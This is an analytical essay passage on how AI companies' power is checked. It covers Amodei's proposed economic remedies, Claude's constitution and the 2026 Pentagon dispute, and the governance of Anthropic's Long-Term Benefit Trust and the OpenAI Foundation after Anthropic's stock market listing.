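In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. That seems right for the remedies against seizures of power. The economic remedies are less developed, and taxation is the only one that could bind an unwilling company. Amodei gives no tax rate and leaves open whether the tax should be general or fall on AI companies, so his proposal is less specific than the 2.5% levy Altman proposed in 2021.

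Taxation also addresses only half of the problem he describes. It would reduce the fortunes that buy influence, which is important. But it would not make the economy need the population again, and it could create the dependence on payments that Kulveit and colleagues warned about. A legislature also has to pass the tax while voters still have enough influence to demand it, so it would be a mistake to wait for proof that they have lost that influence.

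Amodei warns billionaires who might resist that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." This argument could persuade someone in 2026, when the public can still frighten politicians, but it would be much less persuasive in the future he describes, where the public has lost its leverage and a government may have drones and surveillance to control mobs.

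Amodei places a surprising amount of weight on generosity. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is part of his answer, and he admires Rockefeller and Carnegie's sense of obligation. He calls the revival of that spirit "a large part of the way out." The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies "fat chance." Even generous donors decide where their money goes, which is a kind of power. Amodei seems to see this, because he says that those at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power." He doesn't suggest any way to give away power, though he suggests several for wealth.

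Amodei's remaining remedy is for companies to keep their distance from politics. He worries that data centers now account for so much US economic growth that the government and the tech industry have become reluctant to oppose each other. He says Anthropic tries to be "a policy actor and not a political one," and says what it thinks about regulation regardless of who is in office. He adds that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year while it did this.

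Candor is better than flattery, but a company that argues candidly for good policy is still a rich company influencing policy. The distinction was also hard to maintain. In February 2026, weeks after the essay appeared, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Whatever the merits of the cause, the donation used money to influence policy, which Amodei had warned about.

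Amodei describes his measures against job losses, including taxes, as ways to "buy time." He hopes that AI will later help people restructure markets so that they work for everyone. This leaves the design of the permanent solution to AI systems that a few companies control.

### Claude's constitution and the Pentagon

Because Anthropic trains its AI, it has a tool against concentrated power that a legislature lacks. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, and rests partly on the idea that coups need many helpers. According to the passage quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways," even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize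 extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by looking at process, accountability and openness. The process is fair if someone gains power by winning a fair election or making a better product, but not if they use fraud, coercion or a way around the constitution. Power is accountable if courts, elections or a free press can still check it and undo it later. Concealment counts against the person seeking power.

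These tests work well for a coup. A general who asks Claude to plan the arrest of the supreme court fails all of them. They also cover some economic abuses, such as a company hiding a product's dangers from regulators to gain an advantage. But the constitution accepts that ordinary economic life involves seeking advantage, and Claude could not be useful to businesses otherwise. An AI company that wins customers openly and fairly passes the tests of process and openness. It might eventually fail the test of accountability, once governments could no longer realistically restrain it, but no single request to Claude would show when that happened.

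The constitution recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. This helps with a question about household chemicals, where a few of the users may be dangerous, but not when every request is harmless on its own and the problem is their combined effect. OpenAI's Charter has the same gap because it is written about "uses."

Anthropic also writes Claude's constitution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, but keeping it easy to amend leaves a future management free to weaken it. An article in Lawfare argues that calling the document a constitution overstates its legitimacy and obscures who really has the power to shape the AI. Claude's refusals could be a real obstacle to a plotter outside the company or to a lone executive,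 but they are a weaker obstacle to people who control the training.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The historian Jill Lepore documents the refusal in an essay summarized by AI Productivity. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and The Decoder reported that this contract and the company's partnership with the data company Palantir drew criticism.

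On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could also cost it business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

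Both sides had a reasonable point about power. The Pentagon could argue that elected governments, not software suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may decline a sale, and that "lawful" is too weak a limit if Amodei is right that the law would let the government record and analyze every public conversation. It would be better for legislators to set the limit, as Amodei had already suggested in his essay.

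Until they do, a company's refusal protects the public only to the extent that its competitors also refuse. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of Trump's order. Altman said that it contained similar limits, but the Pentagon had shown that it could punish one supplier and find another within hours.

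## Who can overrule the people running the company

Anthropic's executives turned the Pentagon down, but they could have chosen not to. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises about power share this weakness, because the people who made them also decide whether to keep them. Both companies have tried to fix this by letting people outside management choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation chooses them at OpenAI, while at Anthropic the job falls mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

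### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests too, but the public can't replace directors who ignore those interests. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder," one with no financial interest in its profits.

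Most trusts serve particular beneficiaries, such as a group of children, who can sue the trustees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust," whose trustees serve an aim instead. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity while balancing this against shareholders' interests.

The trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else has to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. These are odd enforcers, because stockholders might sue if the trustees were too hard on the company but have little reason to sue if they are too soft. The lawyers mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf.

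The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as one example.

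The trustees' main power is to elect directors, which they do through Class T stock, a special class of shares that only the Trust holds. At first they could elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board later grew to seven directors, and the Trust's share grew to four. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

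The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and loops found on October 7 that the trustees still hadn't replaced him. That left the board evenly split between the Trust's three remaining directors and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for months Dario Amodei held the deciding vote on the board that was supposed to supervise him.

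The Trust also had vacancies, and in October the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. He joined the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). A trustee who might hope for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company. Requiring a gap of a few years between the two jobs would help.

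### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The founders' special share, Class F, came with the listing and gives them 50.1% of general shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these make up roughly 10% of the company, or about 2% after the donations the founders have pledged.

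The founders can use their voting majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the special share follows the public vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three founders left, two would form a majority, so two people could one day cast most of the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies. Amodei also has some additional votes of his own. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports two irrevocable agreements that let him vote shares belonging to charities.

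Founder control is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in that a separate body also chooses directors.

The founders' majority lets them fill three of the seven board seats, including one that investors used to fill. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reported that the Trust's trustees elect three of the other four directors outright but only nominate the last, who may have the tie-breaking vote. Nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Many other accounts give all four seats to the Trust.

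Nasdaq normally expects a company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies." Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The Trust's control of the board has therefore helped a founder get a say over the Trust's own fourth seat. The listing seems to have weakened the trustees, since loops had described four seats that they filled themselves.

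The Trust's position should improve as the founders leave, because its Class T stock has no expiration date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. After the founders' share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any outsider trying to take over the board.

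### How a disagreement would play out

If Anthropic's founders wanted to sell a government agency a powerful new model with no restrictions on its use, the trustees couldn't forbid it, even if they thought the sale would make it too easy for someone to seize power. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described a trust that can block important decisions. But the trust's designers mention only a right to advance notice, so the board would probably have to do any blocking.

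Suppose all seven directors vote on the sale, and the three whom the founders elected vote for it while the Trust's three vote against. If the seventh director supports the sale, it goes ahead, and the trustees have no good response. Replacing their own three directors wouldn't help, because those three already agree with them, and they can't replace the seventh without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority."

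If the seventh director opposes the sale, the board can stop it. The founders' 50.1% doesn't directly help them, because shareholders elect directors and vote on proposals but don't normally approve individual contracts. The same four directors could even dismiss Amodei as chief executive. (In practice the votes might not divide so neatly, since directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from whoever elected them.)

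| Decision | Who has the votes |
|---|---|
| Selling the model | Management, or a majority of the seven directors if the board takes it up |
| Electing three directors | The Trust |
| Electing another three directors | The founders, with 50.1% |
| Choosing or removing the seventh director | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| Ordinary shareholder proposals | The founders, with 50.1% |
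| Overruling the Trust | The founders and employees together |

The power to overrule the Trust has caused the most argument.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the directors. After that, the trustees could have chosen the directors who approved their changes. A supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023, neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the size of that supermajority, saying only that it would grow with the Trust's power.

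*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this last route. The trust agreement was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could override the trustees. If a few big investors held most of the votes, even a high threshold might not protect the Trust. The post concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. A 2024 follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the charter from the state of Delaware to report the voting thresholds for changing the Trust, but the original concerns remained.

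The designers said they wanted an override because the Trust was an experiment, and Anthropic thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try." People who answer to nobody are also a danger. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old nonprofit board with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever owned. A dispute over the Ben & Jerry's board's decisions led several US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. A critic quoted in the article complained that the board could damage Unilever as much as it liked, and Unilever couldn't easily remove it.

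Some kind of override is therefore reasonable, but it matters who holds it, which Anthropic's prospectus partly clarifies. Rijo reports that the company filed the trust agreement as an exhibit, so its terms are now public. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, mainly hold stock with almost no voting rights. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

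The critics were right that others could overrule the trustees, but insiders now hold most of that power. This should reassure people who worried that investors would force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety. It is less reassuring if the worry is that a few insiders might misuse the company's AI, because the trustees would then be trying to restrain some of the people who can overrule them. However, the founders would need the support of a much larger group to overrule the trustees.

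Anthropic gives employees other than its founders a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who quits in protest and joins OpenAI would lose her vote.

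### The OpenAI Foundation and November 2023

Employees have already decided one fight between an AI company's board and its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also applied heavy pressure. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Fortune cites reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead, as Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

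The directors had formal control of the company, but most of its value lay in people who could work elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they helped remove Amodei, and the company's employees would have votes as well as the option to leave. But this is only one case, and the OpenAI board explained itself badly. If the directors had produced evidence that Altman was building secret loyalties into the company's models, many employees might have supported them. Formal control may work better against flagrant misconduct than in a dispute over candor or strategy.

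OpenAI has since restructured, and a 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. If the committee doesn't step in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

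The attorney general's involvement is an advantage because it gives a public official a role in holding OpenAI to the arrangement. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so overruling that board would mean overruling themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she also told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap between the boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

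OpenAI has kept two of the Foundation's directors off the board of the company they oversee. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Two people are a small check, and it would be better if most of the Foundation's directors had no seat at the company.

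### What outside control can do about each route

Boards and trusts like these are most useful against a few insiders who want to misuse a company's AI. Such insiders need secrecy, and directors from outside management can make that harder by asking who is using the most capable models and for what. If Anthropic planned to hand such a model to someone else, advance notice would give its trustees time to alert the directors.

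The directors of a public benefit corporation can also be more careful about who buys it. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they didn't trust him to run it. Anthropic's directors could consider more than the price, and might turn away a buyer who seemed to want its AI for political ends.

But these safeguards have gaps. Davidson and his co-authors worry about leaders keeping dangerous capabilities to themselves, which the power to halt a public release does little to prevent. Anthropic's trustees have a right to information, but most have demanding jobs elsewhere, and they would need to know what to ask for. Strengthening the trustees would also give more power to five unelected people. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, calls selecting them "a gamble of sorts on the character of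 those individuals."

Outside control protects much less against gradual economic concentration. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in "ordinary commercial strategy," which is largely how gradual concentration happens. Neither the Trust's mandate nor the Foundation's limits the company's size, profits or political influence. The Foundation has a reason to prefer growth, since its 26% stake becomes more valuable as OpenAI does.

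"The long-term benefit of humanity" is arguably broad enough to include a fair distribution of power. Anthropic listed large-scale economic disruption among the dangers that led it to create the Trust. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said in a statement from Anthropic (2026) that his judgment would help the company respond to AI's effects on workforces and economies. The trustees could elect directors who wanted Anthropic to grow more slowly or spend less on politics, and those directors would have some legal room to act on their views because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

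They would also have to accept that customers might go to OpenAI or Google, leaving the industry about as concentrated as before. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow its development of frontier AI unless the rest of the industry does too. The trustees can replace some of Anthropic's directors but have no power over its competitors.
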